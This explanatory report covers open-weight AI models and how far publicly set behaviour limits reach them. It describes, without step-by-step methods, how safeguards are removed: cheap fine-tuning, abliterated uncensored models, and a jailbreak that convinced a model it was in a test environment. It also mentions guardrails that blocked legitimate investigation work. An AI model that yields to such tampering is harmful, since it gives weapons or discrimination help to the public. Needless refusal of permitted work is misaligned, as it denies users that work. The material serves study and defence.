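# Open-weight AI models and the enforcement of publicly set limits on AI behavior

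## Limits set by the public, and models whose weights anyone can download

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, for anyone to download. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's help and change how it behaves. Since 2023 several developers and research groups have also run collective processes, which ask members of the public to help write the rules for AI systems through surveys, online deliberation and votes. These rules take effect only where somebody applies them, which may not happen when people run a downloaded model themselves.

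*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that used synthetic prompts, including one in which a manager tells a chatbot that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without a lawsuit. The criteria that participants rated highest for a good answer included warning about the legal risks and not encouraging men-only job advertising. If a public panel made these criteria a rule and a developer trained its chatbot to follow it, the manager would get the warning and no plan on the developer's website. The manager could still get help, without any change to the rule or the website, by downloading an open-weight model that was just as well behaved when it was released. Further training on example conversations in which the assistant helps such managers could continue until the downloaded copy helped with this request too.

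The panel and the manager's workaround are also invented, but the workaround is fairly ordinary. According to Kowatek's *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism*, hobbyists have developed uncensored models for years, some to get made-to-order pornography and some because they object to any paternalism. When OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's restrictions in 2023, some users began running uncensored open-weight chatbots on their own hardware.

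### What a download contains

OpenAI described two stages of training in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a post about ChatGPT. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. For example, it learns to complete the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". It picks up grammar, many facts, some reasoning ability and some of the biases in the text. In fine-tuning, the model trains on a much narrower set of examples. At OpenAI, human reviewers rated possible answers against written guidelines, such as "do not complete requests for illegal content", and the model generalized from those ratings to requests that no reviewer had seen.

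Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, while its tendency to refuse requests comes largely from the fine-tuning that follows. Another round of fine-tuning with different examples can therefore weaken that tendency. It doesn't need to teach the forbidden subject, because that knowledge is already in the model.

A limit trained into the weights is a built-in safeguard. Companies also place system-level safeguards outside the weights, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and account bans. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) counts monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers that surround a model in use. A hosted model runs on another party's computers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Its users are subject to both kinds of safeguard. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the built-in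 kind, and may remove that too. Anyone who changes a released model and uses the result or passes it on is a modifier.

An open-weight model can also be hosted, though people often treat the two terms as opposites. A company may download the model, run it for paying customers and add its own filter. That company is the host, even if it did not train the model.

Limits also differ in who may lift them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a small set of hard rules that neither users nor businesses may override and a larger set of defaults that they may. A user who asks for help making a bomb runs into a hard rule. A user who asks for a roast, a string of jokes at the user's own expense, lifts a default against abuse. A limit that no individual user may lift is called a bound. Someone who has a model's weights can modify the model to remove a bound,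 even without permission.

### How publics came to be asked

The 2023 post was also an early public proposal to let outsiders help set the bounds. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society", and promised to seek public input on both the defaults and what it called hard bounds. It reasoned that a company that made all these decisions alone would fail its own commitment to avoid an undue concentration of power. OpenAI believed that "many" such decisions should be collective and announced pilots, but it did not commit to following their results, so the company kept the final decision. The post concerns OpenAI's own hosted products and does not address bounds on a model that somebody else runs.

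In May 2023, OpenAI's non-profit arm announced in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) that it would give ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test a democratic process on at least 500 people and publish a report by October. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and ultimately decides by a transparent method. Teams could choose from eight questions or write their own. The eight included how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes and within what boundaries, and which categories of content the creators of models should limit or deny. All eight concerned model behavior, which OpenAI chose because it could test a modified model against an unmodified one. The outcomes were not "(at least for now) intended to be binding", and OpenAI described the program as a complement to government regulation. It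 later formed a team to build a system for collecting public feedback and incorporating it into its models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the most complete experiment of that period, which used public input to train a model. The team came from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It built on Constitutional AI, a fine-tuning method in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides the choice between candidate answers. Principles usually take the form "Choose the response that is more X". The developer normally writes the list, but in this experiment 1,002 American adults wrote much of it. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but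 the team had screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI.

The participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool in which people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers had put in 21 statements of their own as examples. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

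Choosing among these took a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a random member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the second:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement gives a low score to a statement that one group dislikes. If 98 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.59, so the statement falls below the final cut-off of 0.723 although most people in both groups support it. The researchers, rather than the public, set that cut-off. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic used for Claude and took public statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 as well, partly to make the comparison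 fair and partly to lower the risk that training would fail. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both used the same pre-training data, helpfulness feedback data, settings and random seeds. The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public one put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than bad. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test of social bias. The two models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). Human raters saw no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, they preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution by 22 Elo points, a gap the team called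 only just statistically significant. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 53 comparisons in 100.

The publicly guided model matched the survey answers of every American political group 2 to 3 points less well than the other model, which the researchers attribute to its declining more often to give political opinions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no measure existed of whether either model obeyed its constitution. They found that the models' behavior differed in the same direction as their constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, the publicly guided model explained the scientific consensus, while the other refused to answer. This is decent evidence that the constitutions influenced behavior, but it would not satisfy someone who has to certify that a given limit holds.

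The researchers removed a participant's proposed statement, "The AI should report illegal activity", because rewriting a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. Reporting needs a mechanism outside the weights. The exercise could turn public wishes only into safeguards built into the model, which are the kind that someone modifying it can try to train away.

The participants wrote statements and voted on them, while the researchers chose the seed statements, the moderation criteria, the cut-off and the final wording. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a different objection, that the process is a kind of majority rule whose principles govern every user of the model, including those who rejected them. Group-aware consensus partly addresses this, since a dissenting group can block a statement, but a lone dissenter who uses the hosted model is still bound by the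 result. A dissenter who has the weights of a comparable model can use that model instead.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a broad survey, concludes that efforts to democratize such decisions "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted", although the large companies have clearly explored them. It also notes that the OpenAI-funded experiments ran into shifting public opinion, bias in selecting participants, and trouble combining views on polarizing questions. The nearest thing to a counterexample is the survey OpenAI published in August 2025, which did change a rule.

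### The 2025 survey

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained the rankings, and scored criteria for a good answer. The prompts covered limits on AI behavior as well as tone and style. They drew on parts of the Spec where reasonable people might differ, including, according to Hitzig and colleagues, the sections on staying in bounds, erotica and gore, and targeted political manipulation.

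OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec and compared its rankings with the participants'. They agreed about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The 80 percent figure may therefore overstate how closely the Spec's text matches the participants' preferences.

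Researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec based on the disagreements, and these went to internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred some and declined others. The accessible accounts of the details are secondary, though they agree with each other: OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). One adopted change clarified that the chatbot may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party, as long as the content does not exploit the traits of an individual or demographic group for manipulation. OpenAI turned down a request for more political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of individualized targeting on a large scale. It deferred a request to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done more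 research and product work, although a large share of participants supported the change and OpenAI said it fitted the company's earlier intentions.

On both requests that failed, the participants wanted a looser rule than OpenAI did, and OpenAI kept its stricter one. In October 2025 the company decided on its own schedule to allow erotica, as the participants had wanted, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, defended the decision against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

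OpenAI acknowledged that it had not shown participants the final proposals and that they had judged each behavior on its own, without weighing erotica against the safety of children, for instance. It conceded that a heavily automated process might not confer enough legitimacy, the standing that gives people a reason to accept a rule. It also said that changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions were less likely to succeed, "especially at the platform-level". Bounds are near the top of that hierarchy, so public input had the least influence on the rules that matter most to anyone who wants the public to set bounds. According to OpenAI's 2026 account, a group of its staff from several departments still approves every final update.

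### Three tiers, and one person who holds them all

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose a framework for who should set which limits. They expected models to adapt more and more to individual users and wanted to define how far this could go. They distinguish the model provider, which makes a model available; the application provider, which builds a product on it; and the end-user. The framework arranges rules in tiers, and each tier overrides those below it.

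| Tier | What it covers | Who puts it in place |
|---|---|---|
| One: immutable restrictions | Responses very likely to be illegal nationally or supranationally, such as terrorist content, written child sexual abuse material and threats of violence | The model provider, which has no choice in the matter |
| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | Whatever the organization that releases, controls or hosts the model decides to forbid or demand | The model provider or the application provider |
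| Three: tailored requirements | The responses a particular user wants | The end-user, within the first two tiers |

This table has no obvious place for a bound set by a public panel. Tier One contains what the law already forbids, and Kirk and colleagues left open which principles should decide what else belongs there. A panel's rule that no legislature has enacted therefore enters at Tier Two, when a provider chooses to adopt it. The rule then binds that provider's users, who cannot lift it, but adopting it remains the provider's choice, and other providers may choose otherwise. The same is true of the rules produced by all the exercises described above.

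The framework also requires different parties to control the different tiers. Kirk and colleagues assumed that providers would act in good faith or, failing that, under regulation, but they recognized that this might not hold. With models like LLaMA, which Meta had released to outsiders, anyone with enough skill and computing power could in principle build, launch and host a personalized system. They warned that this fragmentation makes both audit and enforcement hard. They called the possibility hypothetical, but their paper also mentions over 140,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and GPT-4chan, a model that someone had trained to produce extremely toxic text, which suggest that it was already more than hypothetical. Someone who retrains a model and runs it at home is model provider, application provider and end-user at once. The rule that a lower tier may not override a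 higher one then depends on that person's self-restraint, except where the law applies to them directly.

### What the participants were deciding

A hosted service with a great many users is worth governing even if every determined user can go elsewhere, so none of this makes the public exercises pointless. But they left unclear which AI systems the public's rules were meant to cover. Huang and colleagues told participants that their statements would become rules for training an AI chatbot, and the statements mostly begin "The AI should". Someone who agreed that the AI should never be racist may have had one company's product in mind, or all such systems. Companies' own promises can be unclear in the same way. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed itself to certain red lines, including no help with weapons of mass destruction, "across all deployments of our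 models", and readers may wonder whether a stranger's copy of an open-weight model is a deployment.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) identifies decisions that could be made collectively at each stage of developing an AI system, from whether to build it to whether it has met the agreed conditions for deployment. The exercises of 2023 to 2025 consulted participants almost entirely about values, after someone else had settled the rest. None of OpenAI's eight grant questions was about whether a developer should publish its weights, though that decision strongly affects how far any answer to those questions can be enforced.

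Whether the manager with the retrained model broke the panel's rule depends on what the rule covered. If it covered only one company's website, the manager has broken nothing, and the panel has in effect chosen a product setting. If it covered chatbots in general, the manager has broken it, and neither the panel nor the company that adopted the rule can act on the breach. Anyone who sets a public limit, or claims to have set one, needs to settle whether it binds only hosted services and, if so, what the public has decided.

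## Working out which copies and services a limit reaches

Before anyone can claim that the hypothetical panel's rule about discriminatory hiring holds, someone has to work out which copies and services it could reach. This takes four steps.

1. List every way in which people can use the model. For a popular open-weight model, that includes the developer's own app and API, services that other companies run, products that contain the model under a different name, private copies, and altered copies that strangers have uploaded. The list should also include rival models that would do the same job, because a user whom one model refuses can turn to another.
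2. For each entry, identify whoever runs the computer that the model runs on. That party can read the requests, put a filter in front of the model and shut it down.
3. Find out whether that party has adopted the bound. Being able to apply it doesn't oblige anyone to do so.
4. Estimate how much of the relevant use each entry accounts for.

The share of relevant use that takes place where somebody applies the bound is its reach. If *s* is the share of use that goes through a given route, and *b* is the fraction of that route's use to which somebody applies the bound, then

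reach = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ

The *b* values come from asking companies what they do. The *s* values are much harder to get, because nobody sees all the use.

### Who can do what

Most routes fall into one of four cases. A closed model, in this table, is one whose developer keeps the weights to itself.

| Case | Filter | Monitor | Update | Ban a user | Switch off | Built-in safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
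| Closed model, hosted by its developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer | Developer, for everyone | Present |
| Open-weight model, hosted by another firm | Host | Host | Host, if it chooses to install a new version | Host, from its own service | Host, on its own service | Present, unless the host serves a modified version |
| Downloaded and unmodified | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody outside; an organization can exclude its own staff | Whoever runs the copy | Present |
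| Downloaded and modified | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody outside; an organization can exclude its own staff | Whoever runs the copy | Weakened or gone, if the modifier wanted that |

The developer of an open-weight model has no power in any of the last three cases. It can publish a corrected version, but hosts and private users decide whether to install it. Some developers also host their models and control their own services as fully as developers of closed models do, though their customers can get the same models elsewhere.

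Microsoft and NVIDIA take a similar view in joint guidance for companies. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they hold that a system's risk depends not only on its openness but also on how people use the model and what safeguards surround it. An organization that runs its own copy can add safeguards, and the two companies recommend input and output filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. A hospital or bank that runs a private copy could therefore apply a publicly set limit to its staff's use quite thoroughly.

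It can be hard to tell an unmodified copy from a modified one. Other people may have altered or repackaged a model before an organization obtains it, and merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise checking a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file matches the one the developer published. Testing the model's behavior can't confirm this. Anyone who counts a copy as "unmodified" under a public limit should know whether someone has checked its signature.

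### Hosts that can apply a bound but need not

A public limit does not always hold on a hosted API, and it can still have some effect on a downloaded model, because an unmodified copy keeps some safeguards.

Some hosts sell access to models with few limits. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a 10a Labs study by Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), describes Venice.ai, which offers 144 models through an API, including mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Venice.ai also commissioned a version of an open-weight Mistral model that, by the company's own account, refuses only 2.2 percent of the time. It charges 20 cents per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) for a product called Venice Uncensored 1.1. Because every request passes through its API, the company could filter them all, but it has chosen to sell a model that rarely refuses.

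More ordinary hosts may differ in whether they apply a limit. The service OpenRouter passes each request to one of more than 80 companies that run models. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超*, explains that several of these companies may offer the same open-weight model, and that OpenRouter chooses among them by factors such as price and uptime unless the customer specifies one. Two identical requests can therefore go to different hosts. If only one of those hosts applies the panel's rule, the employer who asks twice for help with a discriminatory job advertisement may get a draft after first being refused.

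Customers may also not know which model they are using. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees' chairmen want American firms to use fewer Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Still, the problem affects step 1, because a list of products by brand name will miss some that use the model.

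Unmodified downloads keep their built-in safeguards and lose only the system-level ones. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone", which is too broad for unmodified copies.

Limits built into a model may not be very firm. A researcher at the security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by tampering with its system instructions, the standing text that tells a model how to respond, and convincing it that it was in a test environment. The model then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard, which said the whole process took a week, alerted Moonshot but had not received a reply. If this happened on a hosted service, the host might notice and close the gap,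 but on a private computer only the user would know.

### The switch-off of June 2026

A developer can withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the order did not require a general shutdown, and Anthropic chose one to be sure of complying.

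Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown of Claude Mythos and Fable the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Access to its other models continued. According to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026), both models returned on July 1, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The commentator aicentral, in *The Undercut*, puts the interruption at 18 days.

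A letter could not shut down a model that people have already downloaded. On June 13, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, an article opposed to restricting open models. A week later, a government could have pressed hosts to stop serving GLM-5.2, but it could not have removed the copies on private machines.

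In the June episode, the Commerce Department's rule depended on whether a user was a foreigner, which the developer didn't know, so the rule ended up applying to everyone. The same problem could arise if a panel votes to allow something only for adults or licensed professionals, because hosts may not know which users qualify. They would then have to collect more data about their users or apply the rule too widely or too narrowly.

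Even the developer of a closed model can't make a limit hold perfectly. Anthropic said that it had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden capabilities. It also said that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrower jailbreaks and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually. The company tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, monitored use to catch the successful ones, and began keeping customer data for 30 days to study them. Anthropic made these claims about its own product during a dispute with a regulator. Its admission that the safeguards can fail is easier to believe than its claim that they are better than any deployed before, because the admission runs against its interest.

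A company that hosts a model can monitor its use and act on misuse that its safeguards failed to stop, which it can't do for copies people run privately. CBS News reported that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Limits on hosted services can also block legitimate work, so a user who leaves a service because of them may have a good reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site's staff tried to investigate using advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to open-weight models.

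A government department and Anthropic made the June decision without any public process. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reported that it came 10 days after an executive order that let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government vetting before release. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, and said the one it knew of involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A public that wanted to limit hosted models would need the same power the department and the company used in June to stop or change a model.

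### How much use goes to open-weight models

In August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from OpenRouter's data. It is probably the best figure available for the United States, but it is easy to misread.

All of those tokens ran on hosted services, so the 60 percent excludes private copies and counts only use that a host could have limited. On OpenRouter's American traffic, if every developer of a closed model adopted a rule and no host of an open-weight model did, the rule's reach would be 0.4. If the hosts that carry half of the open-weight tokens also adopted it, its reach would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. These adoption rates are invented, but the arithmetic suggests that persuading hosts could matter as much as persuading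 developers.

OpenRouter's data leave out some use of both open-weight and closed models. The House committees warned that figures from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open-weight models, because companies can run them on their own machines. JDN cautions in *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the large cloud providers, so their tokens never appear on OpenRouter. What people type into a developer's own chat app doesn't appear there either. JDN thinks this is probably why OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's users are also likely to be people who shop around between models, which is the service's purpose. So the share of open-weight models in all American use could be well above or well below 60 percent.

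Vercel's AI Gateway, a service of the same kind, offers a partial check. Open-weight models processed 56 percent of its tokens in August, up from 13 percent in April, but accounted for only 14 percent of spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. These shares imply that the average token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. Open-weight models can therefore be presented as dominant or marginal, depending on whether tokens or spending is cited. Neither share measures how many people use the models. One program that calls a model all night can use more tokens than a great many conversations, and 一色 suspects that such programs, more than people chatting, explain OpenRouter's growth.

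OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from about 4.9 trillion tokens in a week of September 2025, by 一色's reading of its public chart, to 210 trillion in the week that ended on November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Of those 210 trillion, 111 trillion went to Chinese models. Use of individual models rises and falls within days, especially when they are free. In one week around the start of September, use of a Tencent model grew almost fivefold. So a share from August is worth checking again before anyone relies on it.

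None of these figures measures *relevant* use, which the definition of reach requires. More than half of OpenRouter's traffic is programming, according to aicentral. That makes it useful for assessing a rule about writing malicious code, but of little use for estimating how many managers ask a chatbot for hiring advice, or which chatbot they ask. People who want something forbidden are also more likely than average to use copies or services the rule doesn't cover, so a bound that reaches 70 percent of all use may reach a much smaller share of the use it was meant to stop.

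### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

When a limit stops someone on one service, they may succeed on another. Displacement is the share of blocked attempts that then succeed on a model without the limit. It depends partly on whether that model is good enough for the purpose.

Most published estimates compare Chinese models with American ones. This is a fair substitute for comparing open models with closed ones, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese and the strongest closed models American. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports two estimates of the gap. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by about eight months across cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. Kyle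 Chan of the Brookings Institution put the gap at six to nine months. By July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology considered GLM-5.2 comparable to an American system released six months earlier, according to Exame's *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026).

Test scores sometimes make the gap look smaller. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's composite index, three points behind the top closed American model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the same index. But aicentral puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps. The gap depends a good deal on the test and on whether a rival has just released a model, so a comparison made on the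 day an open-weight model comes out will generally make that model look stronger.

In cybersecurity the lag may be shorter. The House committees cite an American developer's September 2026 finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in this field. Their own example implies a lag of about five months, which is not much shorter, but it should worry a public panel that a capability withheld from the public became available for download in that time.

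A reasonable working figure is that open-weight models lag about half a year behind closed ones, and how much this matters depends on the limit. The newest models may be able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons in ways that older ones can't, so a rule that stops closed models from helping can delay a determined user. The lag doesn't matter for rules against writing erotica or disguising a discriminatory job advertisement, because much older models can do both.

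There is little direct evidence of displacement. According to aicentral, American firms' use of Chinese models surged while Fable 5 was unavailable in June. But Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's traffic had been high since February, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the suspension.

### Counting copies without safeguards

Garcia and colleagues made the most detailed public count of models whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed. They searched Hugging Face for 43 telling keywords and 12 more ambiguous ones, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (the site's individual listings), dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rejected 30 percent of these as false positives, which left 12,360.

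| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

A compressed copy stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average.

The count is uncertain because no human checked GPT-5's sorting and the team didn't measure its error rate. It also leaves out private repositories and other sites, including the Chinese platform ModelScope. But other counts are similar in size. Garcia and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used different methods and found 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models. CBS News found more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the hobbyists' word for a model that no longer refuses. The number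 has probably grown since March. A tool released in late 2025 made it possible to remove safeguards with a single command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that removing an original model from Hugging Face "does not meaningfully reduce availability", because copies remain under other people's accounts, in other formats, and in other collections such as Ollama, a service from which people can install a model with one command. They infer this from the pattern of copying and did not test what survives when a model is deleted. Other people had made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 original models. Triangle104, a prolific copier, disappeared from Hugging Face after the team had collected its data. They state that Triangle104's 936 compressed copies persist elsewhere, but they did not trace each one. The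 inference is still strong, because deleting a model from a website does not remove files that people have already saved.

Copying is more concentrated than production. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, most of them only one, while three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. Action against a handful of copiers would therefore affect more of the supply than action against hundreds of producers. It would also affect many models that are not uncensored. One of the three copiers, RichardErkhov, had converted more than 26,000 models, and only about 6 percent of his output was uncensored.

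The count of 12,360 repositories doesn't measure the number of users, let alone the amount of harm, because a repository may have thousands of users or none. Uploads and use are only loosely related in the team's data. The team found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend an uncensored model. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, at about the time Ollama made such models easy to install and months before the surge in uploads. The Dolphin family of models powered 30 percent of the applications. Most of the other models on Hugging Face may have hardly any users.

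Garcia and colleagues classified 411 of these applications, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, for example because their makers designed them for fraud or for writing malware. They called the rest ambiguous, since the software could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The largest group was general-purpose chatbots, and 92 applications were for sexual role-play or stories.

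## Testing whether a limit survives modification, and building one that does

Thousands of uncensored models exist partly because refusal training usually comes last, on top of the model's existing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities it leaves in place. The abilities seem to be gone, but a little more training on a related task brings them back.

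The developer also has much more work to do than the modifier. It has to teach the model to refuse a huge variety of requests, including ones nobody at the company has thought of, and may use thousands or millions of examples. The modifier needs only enough examples to change the model's general tendency, because the model generalizes from them as it did from its original safety training.

### The 2023 finding

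In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how few training examples it takes to remove a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, the latter through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Customers of that service upload examples and can use the resulting model, but OpenAI does the training on its own computers and never gives them the weights. After training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with nearly any harmful request. Llama-2 also lost most of its safeguards after training on no more than 100 examples.

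To score the models, Qi and colleagues took 11 categories of forbidden use from Meta's and OpenAI's published policies and collected 30 harmful requests for each. GPT-4 then graded the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. The models are long out of date, but the study showed that a hosted model can lose a limit too if its host sells fine-tuning.

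A host can do more about this than the developer of a downloaded model. It can inspect the customer's training data, test the adjusted model before handing it over, and keep a filter in front of it. Inspecting the data is not enough on its own, because Qi and colleagues got much the same result with ten examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic. So a company's claim that a public limit holds on its service may not cover the models its customers have fine-tuned.

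Harmless training also weakened the safeguards, though less. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, the models complied with harmful requests more often. They suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. In their example, a company adapts a model into a study aid for high school students, trusts the original safeguards, and doesn't notice that they have weakened. The same could happen to a hospital or bank that fine-tunes its private copy on its own documents. Such organizations should test the limit again after each round of training.

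### What a test has to fix in advance

No built-in safeguard survives everything. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of what researchers have yet to solve, state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The practical aim is to make removal burdensome. A claim of tamper resistance is therefore a claim about cost, and it means little until the tester has fixed three things:

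- The bound, written as a set of requests and a rule for scoring the answers.
- The modifier's budget, meaning how much training, what data and how many attempts the test allows.
- The loss of general ability beyond which a modified model no longer counts. A model that agrees to everything but has become too incompetent to help is not much of a threat.

The tester then measures the model's behavior before and after modification.

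Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a standard test along these lines, *TamperBench*, and applied it to 21 open-weight models. They tried nine kinds of tampering. Two retrain the model on harmless data, as an ordinary business might, and six retrain it on harmful data. The ninth disturbs the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. For each combination of model and tampering, they searched through 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model without reducing its general ability by more than a tenth.

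If *M* is the released model, *a(M)* is the model after some modification *a*, *H* is its harmfulness score and *U* is its score for general ability, the worst case is

worst case = the highest H(a(M)) among all modifications within the budget for which U(a(M)) ≥ 0.9 × U(M)

They measured *U* with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For *H* they used StrongREJECT, which grades each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

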